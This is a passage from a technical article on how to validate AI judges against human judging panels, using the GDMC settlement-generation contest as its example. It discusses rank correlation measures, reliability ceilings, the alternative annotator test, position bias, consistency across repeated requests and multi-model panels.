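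Here *d* is the difference between an entry's two ranks. P moves two entries by one place each, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12 / 120 = 0.9. Because the differences are squared, one large move lowers ρ more than several small moves that add up to the same distance.

| Measure | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
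| Same winner | Yes | No | No |

Q and R each get four pairs wrong, so they tie on tau. R ranks the panel's last-placed entry first, and that move of four places reduces Spearman's correlation to zero. An organiser who mainly worries about badly misplaced entries would therefore learn more from Spearman's correlation, while tau is easier to explain to entrants because it is based on counting pairs.

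None of these measures reflects the size of the gaps between scores. P swapped second and third, which the panel scored 0.24 points apart, but it would also have scored 0.8 and 0.9 if it had swapped the bottom two entries, which are 1.70 apart. P's mistake is very minor, since the panel's own scores also put PanderWorld second if adaptability is left out, and the resulting ranking matches the official one exactly as well as P's does.

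For a contest with prizes, picking the same winner may matter most. With five entries, a judge that swapped first and second place would still have a tau of 0.8, but it would give the 500 dollars to the wrong team. However, comparing only the winners uses very little of the ranking. A judge that chose at random would pick the right winner one year in five, though it would do so three years in a row only once in 125 attempts.

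### What a small contest can establish

Five entries can be ranked in 120 orders. One matches the panel's ranking exactly, and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours. A judge that ranked the entries at random would therefore do at least as well as P in 5 cases out of 120, or about 4 per cent, which is just under the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

This reasoning holds only for a judge chosen before the contest. If ten people entered judges in the sister contest that Thawonmas proposed, and all ten ranked at random, the chance that at least one would reach a tau of 0.8 is about 35 per cent. GDMC's first contest had only four entries, so a random ranking would have a 17 per cent chance of coming within one swap of the human ranking. With the eleven entries of 2020, a random judge would be as unlikely to reach a tau of about 0.42 as to reach 0.8 with five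 entries.

Doing better than chance is a low standard. An organiser who wants to replace the panel needs to know how close the agreement is, and a 95% confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data. One can approximate this interval for Spearman's correlation by converting ρ to *z* = ½ ln[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)], adding and subtracting 1.96 × 1.06 / √(*n* − 3), and converting both ends back. For an observed correlation of 0.9, the intervals are as follows.

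| Entries | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 to 0.99 |
| 11 | 0.63 to 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.82 to 0.94 |

The approximation is crude for five entries, but the width is realistic. P could be an excellent judge or one with almost no skill.

The bootstrap is a more flexible method that simulates repeating the contest by resampling the data. For GDMC, it would draw a new panel of the same size at random from the original judges, allowing repeats. It would then average the new panel's scores, rank the entries and compute tau against the AI judge's ranking. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95 per cent of the tau values form the interval.

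*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compares AI judges' rankings of nine chatbots with a ranking based on human votes. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous chatbots' answers and choose the better one. Five AI judges compared the same 4,000 pairs of answers, and each judge's choices were used to rank the chatbots. The median tau between the judges' rankings and the human ranking was 0.67, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.72.

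That interval shows how the result might change with other votes on the same nine chatbots, but not how the judges would rank nine different ones. A researcher could resample the generators too, but with five GDMC entries the average resample would contain only about 3.4 different programs. A better remedy is to add generators by running an AI judge on the GDMC entries from every year. Counting pairs only within each year would avoid assuming that different panels used the scale the same way. The 2018, 2020 and 2024 contests alone would provide 71 pairs, although pairs that share a generator are not independent evidence.

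Like the correlation between human judges, tau depends on which generators take part. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues tested AI judges on systems of similar ability, as developers do when they compare two versions of one model, and found that every judge correlated poorly with people. A high tau over generators of mixed ability is therefore weak evidence that a judge can separate first place from second.

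### Single works and generators

An AI judge can disagree with people about many individual works and still rank the generators correctly. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of settlements, each with one from generator A and one from generator B, and prefer A's in 700 of them. Two AI judges compare the same pairs, and each agrees with people on 600 of them.

| | Steady judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
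| Agrees when people prefer A (700 pairs) | 420 | 300 |
| Agrees when people prefer B (300 pairs) | 180 | 300 |
| Total agreement | 600 | 600 |
| Votes for A | 540 | 300 |
| Votes for B | 460 | 700 |

The steady judge's errors favour A and B equally often, so they largely cancel out and it correctly ranks A first. The biased judge agrees with humans on single pairs at the same rate, but its errors all favour B because it overrates something B does, such as lighting every street with torches. As a result, it ranks B above A.

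Comparing more works makes the steady judge more likely to reach the right answer, but it makes the biased judge more likely to reach the wrong one. Each of the steady judge's votes has a 54 per cent chance of going to A, so the chance that A wins a majority is about 66 per cent with 25 pairs of works, 79 per cent with 101 and over 99 per cent with 1,001. If five generators were ranked by quality, and each vote had the same 54 per cent chance of going to the better of two neighbours, the steady judge would get all four neighbouring comparisons right about 98 per cent of the time, using 1,001 separate pairs of works for each.

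Both patterns appeared in the Chatbot Arena experiment, in which Han and Kim compared each AI judge with single votes and with the ranking of the nine chatbots.

| AI judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

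Haiku ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of chatbots as people did, even though its kappa was only 0.27. The kappa is low partly because each verdict is compared with a single user's vote, and that user may have had unusual taste. The two top judges are small, cheap models. Their verdicts match the voters' preferences more closely than the larger models' do, but that does not make the verdicts more correct.

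People clearly favoured one chatbot in 23 of the pairs. On 22 of these, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to reproduce the human preference reliably, while on eight it took 50 or more human votes. Luna failed to reproduce the preference on 16 pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts, because its errors did not cancel out. This bias is hard to see from tau alone, because with only nine chatbots, every judge's tau was within the range that randomly placed errors could produce.

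Developers who have no human votes sometimes check one AI judge against another from a different company. Luna had a statistically significant preference on 14 of the 23 pairs, and half of these preferences were wrong. When Han and Kim kept only the ones that Haiku shared, eight remained, and seven of those were right. But Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were both wrong on the same one, so comparing them did not reveal the error. Without human votes, a developer cannot tell whether the second judge helped.

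In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) had 48 AI judges assess the answers of 63 chatbots to 500 requests. The best judge's ranking had a tau of 0.83 with the Chatbot Arena ranking, so it put roughly 166 of the 1,953 pairs of chatbots in the wrong order. The judges that did best on single answers were not always the best at ranking chatbots. The method of asking for a verdict mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Most models ranked chatbots better when they scored each answer than when they compared it with a fixed reference answer.

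A bias is most damaging when it affects a whole class of generators. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) examined programs that rank search results. Human judges ranked certain programs that use no language model above all those that do, and AI judges completely reversed the order. In a contest, a bias like this would penalise an entrant who tried something new.

In the 2024 GDMC, each generator built only three settlements, which limits how much averaging can reduce random error. An AI judge could score hundreds of settlements from each generator at little cost, and averaging those scores would remove most of its own random error. The human panel's ranking would still be based on three settlements per generator, and the AI judge's biases would remain.

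Agreement on single works also depends on how a researcher groups them. With five generators and three maps, a researcher could correlate the AI judge's scores with people's scores across all fifteen settlements, or do so across the five settlements on each map and then average the results. If the judge's scores depended only on the map, low for the steep island and high for flat ground, it might do well by the first method if people scored the same way, but it would show no agreement by the second. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) notes that the yearly contest for measures of translation quality used three grouping methods in 2022 but only one in 2021 and 2023.

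### The ceiling

A perfect AI judge would not match a human panel perfectly, because the panel's scores contain noise. Classical test theory, the standard theory of measurement error in exams, gives the highest correlation to expect. It divides the score a work receives into two parts:

*X* = *T* + *E*

An observed score *X* is the sum of *T* and *E*, where *T* is the true score, the average that infinitely many similar judges would give, and *E* is the error from the particular judges used. If errors are uncorrelated with true scores, the variance of *X* is the variance of *T* plus the variance of *E*. Reliability, *R*, is the share of the variance of *X* that comes from *T*, or Var(*T*) / Var(*X*).

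Now suppose an AI judge has no noise and gives every work exactly *T*. Its correlation with the human scores is the covariance of *T* and *X* divided by the product of their standard deviations. Since *E* has no connection with *T*, that covariance is just Var(*T*), so

*r* = Var(*T*) / √[Var(*T*) × Var(*X*)] = √[Var(*T*) / Var(*X*)] = √*R*

Salge and colleagues found that the judges' scores in GDMC's first year correlated with one another at 0.51 on average. This limits a noiseless AI judge to a correlation of √0.51 = 0.71 with any one judge. The average of all eight judges' scores has an estimated reliability of 0.89, which raises the limit to √0.89 = 0.94.

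For an organiser who wants to replace one panel member, a more useful figure is the correlation that a judge as noisy as one human would reach. Uto (2026) derives this in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* as √(*R*₁ × *R*), where *R*₁ is the reliability of a single person's scores.

| Target | One more human judge | Noiseless judge |
|---|---|---|
| One GDMC judge | 0.51 | 0.71 |
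| Average of eight GDMC judges | 0.67 | 0.94 |

An AI judge that correlated at 0.60 with the panel's average would beat the 0.51 correlation between pairs of people but still be worse than an ordinary ninth judge. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares two figures of this kind. The AI judge correlated at 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158. By the formulas above, one expert would correlate at roughly 0.34 with the average of 16 such people. The AI judge is still well ahead, but by much less than the difference between the two published figures.

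The gap between the ceiling and a single rater's correlation with the panel average widens as the panel grows. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used 80 trained people to score the fluency of language learners. Their average was reliable enough to put the ceiling at 0.99, but a single rater's correlation with that average was only 0.62.

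Uto tested the formulas on 1,000 simulated essays with known true scores. Two simulated markers, whose errors were about two points on a scale from 0 to 10, agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.68. A perfect judge agreed with their average score at 0.89, close to the formulas' estimated ceiling of 0.90. Researchers who treat agreement between two people as the upper limit for a machine therefore set that limit too low.

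The square root applies to correlations between scores. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.94 corresponds to a tau of about 0.79 between rankings. Even a noiseless judge would then order only nine pairs in ten the same way as a panel of eight. If the panel in the 2024 contest was as reliable as the first, such a judge would be expected to make about one swap, as P did.

Estimates of the ceiling on a judge's correlation with human ratings are imprecise when the ratings are unreliable. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. The reliability of those averages was only 0.093, which gives a ceiling of about 0.30. Because the reliability is itself uncertain, the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40. An AI judge with a correlation of 0.25 could therefore be close to the ceiling or well below it.

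The basic formula leaves out the AI judge's own noise, which is usually present. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) includes it by multiplying the AI judge's reliability by the human panel's before taking the square root. If an AI judge's reliability were 0.7, its ceiling against GDMC's first panel would be √(0.89 × 0.7) = 0.79. The basic formula also leaves out differences in human noise between works. For example, human judges may agree that a ruin is bad but disagree about an underground city for pandas. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) gives a way to estimate the ceiling in that case. The square of this estimate should equal the correlation between two rounds of human ratings, so a researcher with a second round can check it.

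All of this assumes that errors are independent, both among the human judges and between them and the AI judge. A mistake shared by the whole panel counts as part of the true score, so an AI judge must make the same mistake to reach the ceiling. An AI judge can exceed the ceiling if it shares errors specific to the people it is tested against. GDMC publishes its results, so a model trained on the 2024 scores could reproduce them perfectly. A correlation well above the ceiling is a reason to check whether the judge was trained on the scores, although with four or five generators it could also be due to chance.

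### The alternative annotator test

A correlation does not tell an organiser whether to let an AI judge take a person's place. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced, gives a yes or a no. An annotator is a person who labels or scores works, and the test needs at least three of them. It goes as follows:

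1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each work, measure how close the AI judge is to the remaining annotators, and how close the person left out is to them. For labels, closeness is the share of the others who gave the same label. For scores, it is the typical distance from their scores (the root mean square).
3. Count the share of works on which the AI judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the AI judge. A tie counts for both.
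4. Subtract a margin, ε, from the person's share, because an AI judge is cheaper. The AI judge wins against this person if its share is still significantly higher than the reduced figure.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several significance tests at once.

The AI judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, which means at least two on a panel of three. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, and find that 50 to 100 works are usually enough.

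One study tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten collections of human verdicts. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbots' conversations, which is the task in the set most like choosing between two stories.

The test's main strength is that it compares the AI judge with a real person. No human matches the majority all the time on a subjective task, so the AI judge doesn't have to either. But a judge can pass the test without being able to rank anything. For example, suppose an AI judge gives a 4 to each of the four settlements that Ana, Ben and Cleo scored in the previous section. The table shows the result when Cleo is left out.

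| Settlement | Ana and Ben | Cleo | Cleo's distance | Distance of a constant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 and 1 | 5 | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| X | 4 and 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Y | 5 and 3 | 6 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| Z | 6 and 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

Out of four settlements, the constant judge is at least as close as Cleo on three, Ben on four and Ana on three. Cleo is at least as close as the constant judge on two, Ben on two and Ana on three. If the same proportions held over 100 settlements, the constant judge would beat all three people at the margin for experts and pass the test.

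Something similar happened with real data. People gave 89 per cent of the machine-written summaries in one collection the top mark for consistency with the source text. The small model Mistral-v3 also gave mostly top marks, so it ranked as the best judge by average closeness to the human marks, even though the correlation between its marks and theirs was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer marks, or running the test on ranks instead of scores. A contest organiser needs the order of the entries, and so should choose ranks.

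The margin is another weak point. When the researchers varied it for four models, nearly all passed on every collection with a margin above 0.3, and nearly all failed below 0.05. The verdict therefore depends heavily on a number the user picks. The recommended margins are also largest where the annotators are experts, on the grounds that experts cost more, so an AI judge gets the most leeway in a contest with a distinguished panel.

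The result also depends on the choice of annotators. Careless annotators are easier for an AI judge to beat, so the researchers ask users to report how well the annotators agreed with one another. The test also favors judgments that are close to the majority's, so an AI judge scores higher if it misses a flaw that only one expert noticed.

GDMC could not use the standard version of the test, which needs at least 30 works, because it had only fifteen (three settlements from each of five generators). Public votes have many annotators, but each makes few comparisons. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators compared only ten pairs each, too few to show whether the AI judge had outperformed any individual annotator.

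A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by ignoring who gave which score. It draws three human verdicts on each work, replaces one with the AI judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The AI judge passes if disagreement, which is one minus alpha, grows by no more than 10%. If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's must stay above 0.56, with enough works to rule out luck. The constant judge would fail this test, because giving every work the panel's average score would cut an alpha of 0.60 to about 0.30.

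With a standard prompt, AI judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and task. The researchers could check the test itself on one collection of pictures, because the true labels were known. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Passing the test means little when people barely agree with one another, as was usually the case for generated works. Human alpha was 0.12 for preferences between generated images and 0.04 for generated videos. At 0.04, the rule allows the mixed panel's alpha to fall to −0.06, which is worse than chance, so a judge giving random verdicts could pass. Omar and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a random judge begins to pass once human alpha drops below 0.1, and they advise against using the test unless human alpha is at least 0.2.

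## Consistency of an AI judge with itself

Human judges may recognise a settlement they have already scored, which makes blind repeats awkward. An AI judge normally keeps no memory of earlier requests, so a developer can ask it the same question fifty times without disguising anything. The developer can also vary parts of the request that shouldn't affect the verdict. Four tests of consistency leave the work itself unchanged:

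- Repeat: send exactly the same request again.
- Order swap: ask which of two works is better, then show the same two in the opposite order. A consistent judge picks the same work both times.
- Rewording: ask for the same judgment in different words.
- Scale change: ask for a score out of 5, then for one out of 10. A work that gets 3 on the first scale should get about 6 on the second.

An AI judge can give the same verdict each time a comparison is repeated, yet reverse it whenever the order of the options is swapped. Suppose a judge always prefers whichever settlement it sees first. If a developer repeatedly shows it a walled town and then a fishing village, it picks the town every time. If the village comes first, it picks the village every time. Its repeat agreement is perfect, but its verdicts depend only on order and contain no information about the settlements.

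### Repeating the request

Language models usually choose words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model picks the most likely word each time, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, left this randomness on, had three open models each judge the same material three times, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between each model's runs.

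| Model | Is a summary true to its article? | Which chatbot conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

All of these figures are below 0.80, the usual standard for agreement between people. On the MT-Bench conversations, even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61 per cent of pairs.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used more repeats on fewer items. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. The flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's own most common verdict on a pair, averaged 13.6 per cent. It was about 3 per cent on 14 of the pairs and about 24 per cent on the other 15, which were mostly coding, writing and reasoning tasks. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so flips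 should be rarer when one answer is clearly better.

Taking a majority of several verdicts removes much of this noise. Suppose a judge returns its usual verdict on a pair 70 per cent of the time, and the only other verdict is the opposite one. In eleven independent calls, the usual verdict wins if it comes up at least six times. The chance of exactly *k* usual verdicts is

P(*k*) = [11! / (*k*! (11 − *k*)!)] × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ

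Adding this up for *k* from 6 to 11 gives 0.92. The same calculation for other judges and numbers of calls gives the following chances that the majority matches the usual verdict.

| Usual verdict in one call | 3 calls | 11 calls | 51 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 76% |
| 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99% |
| 90% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

In Yagubyan's data, a single call agreed with the judge's majority verdict over 50 calls 86.6 per cent of the time. Three calls raised this to about 90 per cent and eleven to 95 per cent. Three calls would have reached 95 per cent if every pair had the average flip rate, but the flips were concentrated on the harder pairs, which needed 15 calls to reach 90 per cent and more than 50 to reach 95. A contest organiser could therefore save money by making a few calls on every pair and adding more only where the verdicts split.

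The same two judges also gave noisy scores, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way for a single score on a scale from 1 to 10. With that much noise, an AI judge would need about 50 scores for each entry to distinguish a gap like the 0.24 points between second and third place in the 2024 GDMC from chance.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces flips but does not eliminate them. It cut GPT-4o-mini's average flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to how the provider's servers batch and round their calculations. A low temperature can also hide uncertainty. A judge that leans towards one settlement by 51 to 49 may pick it every time at temperature 0, so the developer cannot see that the verdict was close.

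A stable verdict can still be wrong, so Haldar and Hockenmaier also compared the judges' verdicts on the summaries with human labels. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised Qwen 3's accuracy from 79.4 to 80.6 per cent and DeepSeek's from 69.8 to 72.3. With randomness turned off, both models scored slightly below a typical single run, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs.

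### Swapping the order

Position bias is a tendency to favour a work because of where it appears. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it alongside repeatability in a study of 21 AI judges from nine providers, with about 541,000 judgments in all. They used three collections:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 human comparisons
- JudgeBench, with 350 items, including mathematics and coding, labelled for correctness
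- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer

Every judge gave one verdict per item to compare with the human label. Most judges also gave three to five verdicts on each MT-Bench and JudgeBench item, in both orders and at temperature 0. The researchers turned off or limited step-by-step reasoning in most models that offer it, so the results may not apply to judges that reason before answering.

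They show every pair in both orders and define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that go to the first answer. An unbiased judge scores 0, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0.5. Five of the judges scored as follows on MT-Bench.

| Judge | Repeat agreement (alpha) | Position bias | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
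| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, but it also had the strongest position bias. On JudgeBench, where the questions are harder, swapping the order of the two answers changed 37 per cent of its verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 had almost no position bias on average, yet swapping changed nearly as many of its verdicts. Some of these changes favoured the first answer and others the second, so they cancelled out in the average. Some were probably random, since MiniMax also agreed with itself less often when the same comparison was repeated. A developer therefore needs to know the share of changed verdicts as well as the average bias.

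The bias can also favour the second work. In *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on summaries depended on the order. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these cases and whichever came first in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, by 273 to 27. Yagubyan, however, reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer, based on "response A" winning 21 of the 29 pairs. GPT-4o-mini had written every "response A", so it may have been favouring its own writing.

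More capable judges tend to be less sensitive to order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order changed 32 per cent of verdicts from the very small model Qwen3-1.7B, but 12 to 15 per cent of those from several MiniMax models. A simple remedy is to ask in both orders and record a tie unless the same work wins twice. The judge that always picks the first settlement would then produce only ties, which is appropriate because its verdicts carry no information about quality. Combining this remedy with repeats requires many calls, since eleven calls in each order for the ten pairs in the 2024 GDMC would come to 220 for every map.

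### Validating a judge before use

Norman and colleagues also show how much a judge's apparent quality depends on the measure and the test. On MT-Bench, the judges matched human verdicts on 79 to 85 per cent of pairs, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. For each judge, the two figures differed by about 34 to 41 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If the three possible verdicts (first, second and tie) were equally common, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Much of the gap may come from ties, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them.

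The judges' ranking also changed between collections. The largest move was 14 places according to the paper's abstract, but 15 in its full results, where Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. This is partly because the judges' kappas were so close on MT-Bench that small differences moved them several places. The collections also test different things, and a judge that is good at spotting a wrong proof may not be especially good at judging stories.

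The researchers propose a minimum procedure for checking a judge before use:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off. Caching returns a stored answer to a repeated request, which would make any judge look perfectly consistent.
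4. Use at least two collections, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeat agreement is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The procedure would flag Qwen 3 8B at the last step. It would be less useful for MiniMax M2.7, whose low average bias hides how often its verdicts change. It also doesn't test other wordings or scales, and the study used only one set of instructions for comparing answers.

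### Rewording the instructions

A noisy judge will change some of its verdicts even when the wording of its instructions stays the same. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) allow for this by subtracting a judge's agreement with itself on identical instructions from its agreement across two wordings. In one pair, the first wording asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second asks whether it is "accurate". Claude Haiku 4.5 gave summaries the same coherence rating 99.8 per cent of the time when the wording stayed the same and 79.2 per cent when it changed, a drop of 20.6 percentage points.

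The researchers tested 25 judges on 880 items. The average loss was 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, but only 5.7 for judging whether a statement was true and 4.5 for choosing the better of two answers. Much of the difference comes from the scale, because a judge with five options has more ways to change its answer. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss for coherence fell to 7.4 points. GDMC's scale has eleven whole-number scores, so an AI judge using it might change its score even more often, though many of the changes would be by a single point.

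The subtraction can make an unstable judge look robust, because rewording can reduce agreement less when repeat agreement is already low. When Haiku ran inside an agent harness, software that lets a model carry out tasks in several steps, its repeat agreement on coherence fell to 68.4 per cent, and the measured effect of rewording also fell, to 12.4 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about wording when repeat agreement is below 90 per cent.

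Each wording of the instructions can have its own stable majority, so majority votes don't solve this problem. When Yagubyan tried a second set of instructions on ten questions, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The order in which the prompt lists scores or criteria may also matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests this by rotating the list so that each item appears equally often in every position. For GDMC's four criteria, that method would require eight versions of the prompt.

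A judge can also be stable because it largely ignores its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the criterion for judging health conversations without changing the conversations, so that a pass should become a fail. The verdict reversed in only 17 per cent of cases for one model's answers and 32 per cent for another's. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been poor opposites, but the low figures suggest that the judge often ignored the criterion. GDMC's organisers could run a similar test by asking an AI judge to reward settlements that ignore the terrain. If its scores barely changed, its original scores would be weak evidence of adaptability.

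### Changing the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six AI models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Judges could use fractions on every scale, so a finer scale didn't allow finer distinctions. The researchers compared the average human score with the average AI score, using the absolute agreement form of the intraclass correlation.

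| Scale | Agreement between people and AI |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale gave the closest match overall, but not on every kind of task. For MT-Bench's chatbot answers, agreement was 0.570 on the 0–10 scale and 0.517 on the 0–5 scale. Each of the six collections supplied only 25 items, so the order of the scales within any one collection could be due to chance. GDMC's organisers could have an AI judge score past entries on both scales and see which comes closer to the human scores before abandoning the 0–10 scale.

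Li and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with itself across the three scales, after converting all scores to the same range. Agreement averaged 0.96 for questions about moral choices but only 0.74 for chatbot answers, where the small model Mistral scored 0.48. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of this disagreement would probably have appeared even if they had used the same scale three times. Repeating the test on each scale, as in *JudgeSense*, would separate this random variation from the effect of changing scales.

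### Repeats and panels

Averaging a judge's scores over repeated requests reduces random error but not bias, such as a tendency to overrate torchlit streets. Yagubyan's judges had random errors of about 0.60 points per score. Averaging eleven scores divides that error by the square root of eleven, to about 0.18.

A panel of different models could cancel out such biases if each model had different ones. The Spearman–Brown formula can't show whether they do, because it treats everything the judges share as signal. On tasks with known answers, researchers can look at shared mistakes directly and estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

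*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs and found *ρ* = 0.56. The three judges are therefore equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges, even though they come from three companies. Their majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, only slightly above each judge's accuracy alone, which ranged from 91 to 93 per cent.

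Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more independent but did not always improve its verdicts. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority verdict was right on only 91.5 per cent of the same pairs. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for the three leading models.

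*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reached a similar result with nine models from seven families. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7 per cent and its best member 84.2.

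Earlier research favoured panels, but Kohli points out that it compared them with the average judge instead of the best one. Both results can be true. A developer can identify the best judge only by checking judges against known answers or human verdicts. Without those, a panel is a reasonable protection against choosing a bad judge.

These experiments used tasks with an agreed answer, and panels may behave differently on creative work. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the average score of six models had a reliability of 0.97 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but 0.63 for chatbot answers. If the extra disagreement is random, averaging will reduce it. To check whether the models also share biases, an organiser needs human scores for some of the works. GDMC already has these for its past entries.

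## How well AI judges match people on stories and ideas

In published studies, agreement between AI judges and people on stories and ideas ranges from almost none to nearly perfect. The studies differ in the works judged, the people and AI judges compared, and how they measure agreement. Most tested models from 2024 and 2025, which are several generations behind the current ones.

### Stories from Reddit

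Fein and colleagues built *LitBench* from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas, others write the stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. The test has 2,480 pairs of stories from 2023 or later, and both stories in a pair answer the same prompt. A judge gets a pair right if it picks the story with more upvotes.

| Judge | Pairs right |
|---|---|
| Best trained reward models | 78% |
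| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |

The reward models were trained on 43,827 pairs of stories from before 2023, while the other judges in the table were only prompted. The trained models were small, and one of them, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), reached 78 per cent, 20 points more than a prompted Llama of the same size.

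Asking a trained judge to write out its reasons before its verdict lowered its accuracy to 72 per cent. Fein and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps with mathematics but adds noise when a model judges stories. However, their models learned to reason from examples written by GPT-4.1, which was right on only 70 per cent of the pairs. Those examples, rather than reasoning itself, may have caused the drop in accuracy.

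### What an upvote measures

The number of upvotes a story gets depends on how many people see it as well as on what share of them like it. For example, a story posted within an hour of the prompt might be seen by 10,000 people and upvoted by 2 per cent of them, for 200 upvotes. A better story posted six hours later might be seen by only 1,000 people and get 100 upvotes, even though 10 per cent of them upvoted it.

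To deal with this, Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the story with more upvotes was also posted later, so the less popular story had had more time to collect votes. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals were less than 25 per cent apart. The longer story still won 65 per cent of the time, so they removed pairs until short and long stories won equally often. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time levelled off at 65 per cent accuracy. Another, trained on over a million pairs controlled for posting time but not length, reached 70 per cent but strongly preferred the longer story.

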